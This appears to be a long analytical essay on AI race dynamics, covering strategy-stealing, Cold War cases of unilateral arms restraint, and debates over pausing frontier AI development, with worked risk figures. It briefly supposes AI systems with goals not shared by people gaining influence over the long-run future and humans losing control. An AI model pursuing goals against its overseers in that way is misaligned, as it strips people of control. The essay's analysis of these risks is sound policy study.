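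A law can close the gap by taking part of what careless companies gain in each period. A levy of one-fifth would cut their growth from 25 per cent to 20. Cutting it from 80 per cent to 20 would require a levy of three-quarters, which they would have much more reason to evade, lobby against or escape by moving abroad. Governments can also enter a race to the bottom, each weakening its rules for fear of losing businesses to the others. National laws protect careful companies from domestic competitors, but from foreign ones only if the government can keep those competitors out or persuade other governments to pass similar laws.

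### Copying the winning strategy

A good actor might avoid falling behind by growing as fast as everyone else and using what it gains for good ends later. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines this idea for a future in which people compete with AI systems that don't share their goals. The assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI uses to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want.

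The name comes from a proof about certain games in which both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

If the careful actors in the growth example copy the careless ones, they also grow by 25 per cent and keep their 90 per cent share permanently. Even if they first give away half of what they own and then grow as fast as the others, their share falls only to about 82 per cent and stays there. Similarly, Christiano expects that if people care less than AI systems do about the distant future, the AI systems will gain a one-time advantage, but the competition will work the same way. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, replied that people could still lose much of the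 universe's potential value through a one-time disadvantage.

Christiano's assumption is much less reassuring for a careful AI developer. A charity can invest its money now and give it away in 50 years, but a developer can't copy its rivals' recklessness now and take precautions later, because a disaster may happen first. The assumption therefore helps actors whose values concern what they do after winning, but not those whose values limit how they may win.

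Dai also doubted that people could copy the best strategies. An AI that respects its users' wishes may have to respect their mistakes too, while AI systems with other goals exploit those mistakes. Some strategies may also be too complex for a person to understand, let alone copy. Christiano answered that the users need not understand the strategy. They could ask their AI to make money and to make sure that they stay in control of it, and a more capable AI could teach their AI during training which resources are worth having.

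Whether this would work depends on unsolved problems in AI alignment. Christiano worried that many people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He also explained that he had meant the assumption to be granted for the sake of argument. Dai thought nobody had yet justified treating it as the default.

### Which values are expensive

Carlsmith considers what would happen to good values if people had solved the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals they choose. He thinks Alexander's essay doesn't sufficiently distinguish between two kinds of competition. In one, such as an arms race, all sides would gain from an agreement. In the other, some actors' values may give them an advantage, and they may not want to give it up.

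His extreme example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose an agent wants to turn galaxies into paperclips. It would rather not waste them in a race, so it has a reason to agree on a slower pace with its rivals. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, and would enjoy doing it. A well-meaning actor can't bargain with a locust over waste any more than it can in a game of deadlock. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require strong limits on competition, at least from locusts, although he fears that whoever imposes the limits could become a tyrant or stop all progress. (A singleton is the extreme form of this remedy.)

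Carlsmith admits that locusts are a convenient example, because he was free to choose values that would defeat good ones. Real competition may never produce them. Bad actors can also have values that take a lot of resources to satisfy. A strategy that beats one rival may lose to another, and the setting can matter too, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. One commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence will be easier than attack in space. In that case locusts couldn't take what others already held, so the commenter expected leaving them unchecked to reduce the future's value by about 20 per cent.

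Some of the things people value may be useful to any successful competitor. Even locusts would probably need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit their rivals. Nobody knows whether every mind that can reflect on itself and the world is conscious, but if so, a world of locusts would contain a great deal of consciousness. Cooperation may survive where it benefits those who cooperate, as it does between players who expect to meet again. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, beauty, and kindness to the weak, who can offer little in return.

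Other values put a competitor at a disadvantage because they rule out strategies that work, such as lying, stealing or exploiting people. Honesty can still help a company when others can check what it says and remember it, but it is a greater disadvantage when they can't. Carlsmith also points out that people who want to protect frail human beings have a weakness that an enemy can attack. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but he thinks that is too short a time to show that freedom will always be competitive.

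Reflection, of all the values that put an actor at a competitive disadvantage, is the most like a careful AI company's. Someone who stops to ask whether a plan will cause suffering falls behind someone who never asks. The two may not disagree about what is good, since the second person might also abandon the plan if they thought about it. Another commenter's example, a race to launch space probes, would favour whoever was least inclined to stop and think. A developer that skips its safety tests gains the same head start, and its managers may sincerely believe they are as well-meaning as anyone else.

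## What happened when one state stopped first

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union sometimes stopped part of their arms race without waiting for a treaty. Archives and defectors have since revealed much of what the other side was doing, so we can check whether the state that held back lost out.

### A plan for going first

In 1959, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for a state that wants to slow an arms race but doesn't trust its rival. The state should announce a small concession, carry it out, and invite the rival to make a similar one of its own choosing. It should then make several more concessions, in different fields, even if the rival doesn't respond at first. The early steps should carry little risk, and later ones should become bolder only as the rival reciprocates. Osgood called this graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

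*Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two alternatives. A state playing tit for tat makes one concession and waits for its rival to respond before making another. A state using conditional reciprocity states in advance what it wants in return, for example by offering to take 100 warheads off its missiles if the rival does the same.

Osgood wanted the concessions to make the rival stop seeing the state as an enemy. That change could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma trust alone doesn't stop a rival from racing.

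### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon's government announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Leitenberg describes what followed in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities to other uses. Britain, which had also given up its weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The two superpowers then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

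At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a large expansion of its own programme. Between 40 and 50 facilities eventually took part, many of them under civilian ministries or Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war with the United States. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

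Western governments did not grasp the scale of the programme for nearly 18 years. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its main research institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg found that Politburo documents prove he knew about it. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

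The Soviet biological weapons program was about as serious a defection as a careful state could fear, but it did not leave the United States outcompeted. The Soviet Union built spray systems for medium bombers and small bombs for aircraft to drop, and neither could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. The United States also had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads, so it could retaliate against a biological attack without biological weapons. Because the Soviet government denied having the weapons, it could not openly threaten anyone with them.

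The United States was also lucky that no major war broke out. Soviet planners would have used biological weapons against Europe and the NATO forces there, and American restraint did not remove that danger. But keeping an American arsenal might not have removed it either. The Soviet programme began in about 1928, when no other country had one. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the programme's later expansion partly to Soviet biologists, who emphasised military uses to win support for genetic engineering, where their country was behind. The documents that would show the Soviet leaders' reasons are still secret.

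American officials may have encouraged the expansion. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests the messages may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee documents obtained so far, which date from 1986 to 1992, never mention the deception, so its effect is unknown.

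### Two halts to nuclear testing

Nuclear tests are much harder to hide than biological weapons. In 1954, an American test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over a wide area, and protests against testing grew. In March 1958, Nikita Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet tests, reserving the right to resume if other nuclear powers did not follow. President Dwight Eisenhower began an American moratorium that November, on condition that the Soviet Union did not test. Both governments said they wanted to help negotiations for a permanent ban, but the talks stalled over on-site inspections.

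The moratorium lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a large series of tests. It justified them by citing the tests France had started in 1960. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classifies the moratorium as a partial success that then failed.

The Soviet Union gained a head start by preparing while the moratorium was still in force. In a discussion recorded in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a US official named Scoville estimated that the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961 and working hard on weapon designs since 1958. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that it would be hard to test effectively and quickly enough underground. Officials worried most that even a treaty would not stop the Soviet Union from preparing another series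 of tests.

Four days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, President John F. Kennedy ordered American tests to resume too. The United States tested underground in Nevada that autumn and launched a series in the Pacific the next year, so its disadvantage lasted only months. It also became less willing to try another moratorium. Seaborg opposed returning to one without controls in October 1961, according to the U.S. State Department's *October 1961*.

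But Kennedy tried again in June 1963, when he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. Soviet tests paused, and the two countries soon negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The treaty still allowed underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections because each side could detect atmospheric tests from a distance. Bunn and Holloway also credit the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had frightened both leaders and improved communication between them.

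Gorbachev had less success with the nuclear test moratorium he began in August 1985. He extended it several times and asked the United States to join, but President Ronald Reagan's government refused, citing the difficulty of verifying compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The Nuclear Museum adds that a halt would have stopped development of Reagan's planned missile defence system. In April 1986, after two American tests in three weeks, the Soviet government declared itself free to test again, but did not resume testing that year.

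In December 1986, five senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, wrote a secret memo, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center). They counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that holding back any longer "might cause harm to our security". They recommended waiting for the first American test of 1987 and then testing about as often as before the moratorium. They chose this rate to keep the goodwill they had won abroad, but it also suggests that they saw no urgent backlog of tests to make up.

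The Soviet government was less restrained in public. It spoke of "serious sacrifices" to its security, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, and offered to accept on-site inspections. It had reason to make the sacrifice sound large, to put pressure on the United States and to answer critics at home. The memo is better evidence, and it describes only harm that might follow. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, having given up about a year and a half of tests without winning the mutual ban it wanted.

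A Soviet moratorium on anti-satellite tests in the same period had a different result. In 1983 the Soviet Union promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space, and Gorbachev continued its halt on testing them. The Reagan administration responded with a test in 1985. The US Congress then cut off money for further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union kept its moratorium, and similar restrictions lasted until 1995. A concession can therefore succeed by strengthening people on the other side who already wanted to hold back, even if the rival's leader rejects it.

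The Soviet Union conducted its last acknowledged nuclear test in October 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and the United States did not test after 1992. France and China continued until 1996, when all five established nuclear powers signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Russia, the United States and Britain had therefore gone several years without testing while the other two continued. Stopping first did them little harm, because they already had large arsenals that worked. President Bill Clinton concluded that American weapons were safe and reliable without more tests.

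### The cuts of 1991

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of its nuclear weapons were in republics that might soon become independent. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for battlefields and ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the withdrawals conditional on its response. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

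The figures in the table come mainly from Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*.

| Tactical weapons | What the United States did | What Soviet and Russian leaders promised |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-launched | Destroyed about 2,100, including 1,700 from Europe | To destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and mines |
| Naval | Removed all of them from ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, and destroyed about half | To remove all of them and destroy a third |
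| Air-launched | Halved its bombs in Europe, from about 1,400 to 700 | To destroy half |
| Air defence | No cut announced | To destroy half |

Both sides also took some of their long-range weapons off alert. The whole US stockpile fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later, its largest reduction in so short a time. Some Soviet concessions changed less than they appeared to. For example, Gorbachev took strategic bombers off alert that were not routinely on alert anyway.

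Nobody outside Russia knows how many weapons it destroyed. The two sides never agreed on starting numbers or inspections, and Russia's progress reports became less informative until they stopped. In 2004, Russia announced that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* gives estimates of the 1991 Soviet arsenal that range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, so Russia could have eliminated anywhere from 9,000 to more than 16,000 weapons.

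The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that Americans thought putting warheads in "central storage" meant moving them far from the missiles and ships that could use them. Russian officials thought it meant putting a particular department of the defence ministry in charge of them, even if they stayed on a naval base. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved soon afterwards.

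Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success. They estimate that the two sides together cut at least 25,000 tactical weapons, more than any treaty has achieved. Russia announced in 2004 that it no longer considered itself bound, but it apparently kept reducing its stockpile.

The United States stood to lose little even if Russia cheated, because it wanted most of the cuts anyway. Several of its military leaders believed that advanced conventional weapons could do many of the jobs that had once required nuclear ones. NATO allies were resisting new nuclear weapons on their soil, and the Senate had just voted against funding three of the missile programmes that Bush cancelled. Koch reports that the government was prepared to carry out most of the package alone. The initiatives are therefore good evidence that states can cut weapons quickly without a treaty, but weaker evidence that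 they will give up something they value in the hope that others will reciprocate.

### How Osgood's method fits the record

Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear testing came close to Osgood's GRIT strategy. Gorbachev announced it in advance, kept to it for months without a response and repeatedly invited the United States to join. But he asked specifically for a halt to testing, which Reagan's government thought would damage its own plans. GRIT would have let the United States choose a response it considered less damaging.

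In December 1988, Gorbachev tried something closer to Osgood's method, announcing that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years without demanding anything in return. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, more than NATO had requested in 14 years of talks. NATO gave up a planned nuclear missile and agreed to discuss limits on aircraft, which it had previously refused to do. Bunn and Holloway think these troop cuts had more important long-term results than any of the other unilateral measures they studied. The subtitle of RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* raises the possibility that arms control succeeded in spite of his unilateral actions.

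Khrushchev cut more than two million troops between 1953 and 1961 and received nothing in return. Eisenhower's government dismissed the cuts as propaganda forced on him by a weak economy. Khrushchev was also threatening to "bury" capitalism, so he still looked like an enemy. By 1988, the superpowers had signed a treaty on medium-range missiles and were talking regularly, so Americans were more willing to believe a Soviet concession.

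Most of the measures Bunn and Holloway count as successes used conditional reciprocity, including Kennedy's offer in 1963. Leaders find it easier to defend a concession at home if the rival has to give something in return. The 1958 moratorium was also conditional, but it still ended, since a state that has decided to resume testing gains nothing by waiting for its rival to do so first. Bush's withdrawals in 1991 were closer to GRIT, although he listed the steps he hoped the Soviet Union would take.

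Nixon's decision shows a weakness that all these methods share. The Soviet Union appeared to reciprocate by signing the convention while secretly doing the opposite, and the United States had no way of knowing. Americans also could not safely judge the hidden programme by the visible concessions, because Gorbachev was withdrawing tanks while denying that the biological weapons existed.

### What made restraint affordable, and how AI differs

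None of the states that held back in these cases suffered a lasting military defeat because of it, so an actor who holds back alone does not always lose out. But governments mostly chose to give up things they could spare. They seldom renounce a weapon they expect to decide a war, so these cases are poor evidence about what would happen if they did.

The comparison with AI is weakest on military value. A Soviet warhead built in 1985 still worked in 1987, so the moratorium left the country's existing deterrent intact. An AI company that released nothing new for a year and a half would still have its old models, but many of its customers might leave for better ones. Bush could cut thousands of weapons because he had far more than he needed, whereas frontier AI companies have little computing power to spare. Bush acted partly because he worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the state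 collapsed, and AI companies have a similar worry about losing control of AI. That worry could make some kinds of restraint worthwhile even if rivals do not reciprocate.

The harm from trusting the wrong rival was also limited, because each superpower could still destroy the other. Hunter Ash and *Why AGI is not like climate change* both argue that a country that fell behind in a race to AGI might have no such protection. If they are right, a secret AI programme could be far more dangerous to a careful state than the Soviet biological programme was. If the first powerful systems bring only a temporary lead, the risk is closer to that of the 1958 test moratorium, when the United States lost some time but could recover.

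Other states could respond much sooner when the violation was visible. Kennedy responded to the Soviet test of September 1961 within four days, but almost 18 years passed between the Soviet decision to expand its biological programme and Pasechnik's defection. In the repeated game between two developers described earlier, a delay of 18 yearly rounds would raise the δ needed for cooperation from 0.35 to about 0.94. AI lies between these cases, because companies release some models publicly, but training a new one produces no signal as obvious as a nuclear explosion. A secret AI model can also speed up its owner's research, whereas the Soviet Union gained almost nothing from its biological weapons in peacetime.

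Even a visible pause can hide preparations. Soviet scientists designed new weapons for three years without breaking the test moratorium. An AI company that had agreed only to stop training larger models could similarly keep buying chips and improving its methods. Its first model after the pause might then be far ahead of one from a company that had moved its researchers to other work.

A state or company can also limit its losses by choosing steps it can undo. Bush began by moving weapons to storage in the United States and could have sent them back if the Soviet response had been hostile. A pause in an AI project is similarly easy to reverse because the company keeps its computers and unfinished model, though it can't recover the lost time. The United States could restart its tests in 1961 because it had kept its laboratories and test sites, and it had the money to catch up. A small AI company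 that lost its investors during a pause might be unable to restart.

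## What a careful AI company should do when rivals will not stop

An AI company that believes the technology it is building could cause a catastrophe, and that its rivals will build it regardless, has four main options. It can stop and warn the public. It can stop for a trial period and start again if nobody follows. It can try to stay ahead and use its lead for safety work when the danger is greatest. Or it can keep building while trying to get its rivals to adopt better practices.

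| Option | When it makes sense | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop alone | A careful developer would be hardly safer than a reckless one, or stopping would persuade others | Rivals carry on and take over the company's staff, customers and influence |
| Stop for a trial period | Others might follow, and the company can recover from the delay | The trial uses up the company's lead, or nobody can tell whether rivals have stopped |
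| Stay ahead and spend the lead on safety | The lead is long enough to solve the remaining safety problems | The lead is only a few weeks, or the effort to keep it speeds everyone up |
| Stay and raise standards | Rivals copy good practices to win staff and customers | The precautions that matter most are expensive or hard to see |

### If I don't, someone else will

People often defend the last two options by saying that if a careful company doesn't build the technology, someone else will. To test this argument, suppose a careful company has one rival, and each is equally likely to be the first to build a decisive AI. The company's AI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the rival's would have a 40 per cent chance.

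| What happens | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Both keep racing | 30% |
| The company stops for good and the rival continues | 40% |
| The company pauses, the rival continues, and the company resumes with a 40% chance of winning | 32% |
| Both pause until safety research catches up | 5% |

If the rival is certain to continue, the argument is right, because the risk rises from 30 to 40 per cent if the company leaves. But if there is more than a 29 per cent chance that the rival would stop too, stopping for good is better than racing. A trial pause is better than racing if that chance is above about 7 per cent, because the company loses much less if the rival ignores the pause.

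The argument also assumes that the rival's 40 per cent risk is fixed. A rival with nobody close behind it has more time for testing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, a team became much safer once it knew that the other had committed to complete safety. If the rival's risk fell below 30 per cent after the company left the race, stopping would be better even if the rival never stopped. This effect is weaker with several rivals, since those that remain are still competing with each other.

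Staying can also do more good than the table suggests. If the company used a lead to halve its own risk, or persuaded its rival to cut its risk to 30 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 25 per cent. Stopping for good would then be safer only if it had more than a 43 per cent chance of being followed. The choice therefore depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured, and most of the public dispute over it in late 2026 was about those numbers.

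### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, published in the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), a strategy that he thought was becoming too popular among people worried about AI. By his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies that take alignment seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them, and their employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors. Under SURA, countries that take alignment seriously should also ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect a country such as China to keep going. Alexander complains that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

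He doesn't oppose pausing. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue of his, a supporter of a mutual pause becomes exasperated with an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral one. A global pause is also his first choice in *Against SURA*, where he calls it Plan A. Plan C is what to do if Plan A fails. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, summarises Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) as four steps:

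1. The companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead over the others as much as possible.
2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen, and that much of the chance of a good outcome therefore depends on Plan C. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Plan A benefits from public awareness, well-informed politicians and better verification technology, while Plan C benefits from leading companies that take alignment seriously. If the most careful companies close and the most worried employees resign, Plan C loses the people who would carry it out. Alexander thinks SURA would reduce the chances of Plan A as well.

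He argues that SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is almost hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. The first belief matters a lot in the worked example. If the careful company's AI would cause a disaster 90 per cent of the time and its rival's 95 per cent, racing carries a 92.5 per cent risk of disaster. Stopping for good is then better if there is even a 3 per cent chance that the rival will follow. Two people can agree on how rivals would react and still disagree about stopping because one is much more pessimistic about alignment.

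Mowshowitz accepts that Plan A may well fail, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks most of the actions in dispute help both plans, though by different amounts. In his view, an extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C, while a reasonable one would probably help it slightly, though he isn't sure. He also thinks the world as a whole should prepare for both plans, but not every campaigner has to work on both.

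This last point answers Alexander well if only a few people follow SURA. When a handful of researchers resign and explain why, the public hears from credible witnesses, and the companies still employ many others who care about alignment. But if everyone who cares about alignment leaves, nobody is left inside the companies to argue for a pause. So Alexander's objection is stronger against SURA as a duty for everyone than against any one resignation.

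### When every company thinks it is the careful one

Buterin objects to step one of Plan C. He compares it with the openly domineering view of some American technologists, who want their side to win the AI race outright. Alexander's tone is far more careful, but Buterin thinks the two plans are essentially the same. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore build it before anyone worse does.

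Buterin's objection draws on one of Alexander's own essays, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which distinguishes between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. An asymmetric weapon, such as logical debate, works better for people who are right, while a symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for anyone. Racing to build AI is also symmetric, since a reckless company can do it as well as a careful one. Buterin adds that in most conflicts both sides believe they are just, so a rule that the just side should fight would lead both sides to fight.

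In the worked example, the best choice depends on whether the company has judged itself correctly. It believes its own AI carries a 20 per cent risk and its rival's 40 per cent, but it might have these backwards. Racing carries a risk of 30 per cent either way. If the company stops and its rival carries on, the risk is 40 per cent if the company was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. Staying in the race is therefore better only if the company is more likely to be right than wrong. Its rival may have made the same calculation and reached the opposite answer, as in Tan's "Saviour's Trap".

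Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until the summer of 2026, thinks the company has a motive to misjudge its rivals. Zarkesh argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of everyone else who might lead, so a kinder view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's work harder to defend. Zarkesh found a similar motive in individuals, because people who have built their identity on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm.

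Some AI companies may still be safer than others. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an anonymous critique, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but says its models are obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways. That advantage may not carry over to a superintelligence if the company's methods stop working at that level. Outside evaluations are better evidence of a company's safety than its own assessment.

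### A pause that lapses if nobody follows

A company can pause without stopping for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the unilateral pause. He proposes that a frontier company announce that it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research too. The company would move its researchers to alignment and to improving its products instead of dismissing them, and it would resume training if the pause didn't lead others to pause.

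The company could define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition that suits every company. It would then work with other companies and countries to revise the definition so they could adopt it too.

Irving's proposal avoids much of Alexander's criticism because it includes a plan for what happens if the race continues. The proposed pause can be undone, like the reversible steps states took in the Cold War. The company mainly loses time, since it keeps its staff and can go on selling its existing models.

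Alexander also supports an agreement among the careful companies, but he wants them to work it out before any of them stops. Irving disputes that this is easier than stopping unilaterally. A company that promises to pause if others do must later decide whether they really have, and the evidence will be ambiguous. Companies don't usually make large decisions on ambiguous evidence, so some may find it simpler just to stop.

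At the end of Irving's pause, the company faces the same difficulty in deciding whether enough rivals have followed, because AI research is much harder to observe than a nuclear test. The company could reduce the ambiguity by specifying a date, which rivals matter and what each would have to stop, but it would still need a way to check whether they had stopped.

Rivals' public statements suggest that the chance of being followed is well above zero. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But endorsing a slower pace is easy. Zarkesh is more impressed that OpenAI decided in November to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text. Companies guard this information closely, and OpenAI released it without assurance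 that its competitors would do the same.

Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch but notes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to favor it over its rivals. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because later training and safety filters change what the model does. The disclosure resembles the small first concession that Osgood recommended in the Cold War, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would give up something valuable.

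### How much lead there is to spend

Plan C depends on how far ahead the careful companies are of the first competitor that won't join their pause. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how long such a pause could last. In late 2026, the best of them was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and estimates of how far it trailed the best closed models varied.

| Estimate | Gap |
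|---|---|
| Sebastian Raschka, from general benchmarks, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general capabilities index | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, for open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The middle figure comes from a forum discussion, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the index when it came out on 23 October, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first passed that score on 23 April. Abu Baker argues that American companies could therefore slow down for a short time, such as a month, without losing the lead to China. Such a slowdown would need only an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, not an international treaty.

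One company acting alone has much less time. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead when it needs one, because its closest competitors are other American companies. The careful companies could gain several months by agreeing with each other first, so Plan C is far more promising as a joint plan.

The leading companies could also make their lead last longer by slowing down instead of stopping. Suppose they are six months ahead of rivals who continue at full speed. If the leaders stop, their rivals catch up in six months. If they work at half speed, catching up takes a year. Stopping gives them less time, but they can spend all of it studying systems that are no longer changing. With a lead of three months, both periods are half as long.

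These sums assume that followers advance at the same speed whatever the leaders do. But some followers learn from the leaders by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up Chinese AI in this way. If the leaders stopped releasing new models, those followers might take longer to catch up. The gap between released models is also a poor measure of the gap between secret ones. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

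Whether three or six months would be enough depends on how difficult the remaining safety work is. AI systems may do most of that work, which would let the companies achieve more in a short pause. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this could help a lot. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he points out that even automated researchers need time, and that people should prepare for cases where safety requires much more restraint than competition normally allows. Someone who admits that such cases are realistic but rejects restraint in all of them is in effect planning for humanity to die if one occurs.

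Carlsmith also warns that restraint can do harm by letting authoritarian governments get ahead, or by provoking a political backlash without making anyone safer. Unused progress can also build up during a pause, so that society faces a larger and more sudden change when it ends. Timing matters for this reason, and because a company can use its lead only once. A company that pauses too early uses up its lead on systems that were never very dangerous, while one that waits for the last safe moment has to recognise that moment while racing towards it.

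### The race to the top

Dario Amodei rejects both stopping and simply racing for first place. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition spreads them. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry. Companies that compete for staff also have a reason to match each other's good behaviour.

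Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can sometimes have a similar effect.

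A rival competing for the same recruits will copy a practice if losing those recruits would hurt it more than adopting the practice. Competition for recruits could therefore plausibly lead rivals to publish safety research or let outsiders test a model. It is less likely to lead them to accept a six-month delay, which could weaken their position in the market. Recruits, like customers, can also reward only the practices they can observe.

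The spread of embedded evaluators, outsiders who are given access similar to an employee's to inspect a company, fits Amodei's account. Anthropic committed to them voluntarily, as the first step of a three-step plan Amodei had proposed earlier in the autumn. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. But the two events alone don't show how much Anthropic's example contributed.

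Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, which can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

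Zarkesh gives a less favourable account of the same record. At first, Anthropic wasn't sure it should do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. It then came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its safety research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, but thinks the company has sped up the race and put pressure on OpenAI and Google to do the same. Zarkesh also thinks Anthropic's harsh view of its competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

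This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. Even CA23, who thinks the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, says Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. That benefit has to outweigh any time lost because the whole field moved faster. In the worked example, suppose Anthropic's presence cuts its rival's risk from 40 to 35 per cent through better standards, but racing adds five points to the risk from each company. The overall risk is then 32.5 per cent, so the race to the top does not make up for the added speed.

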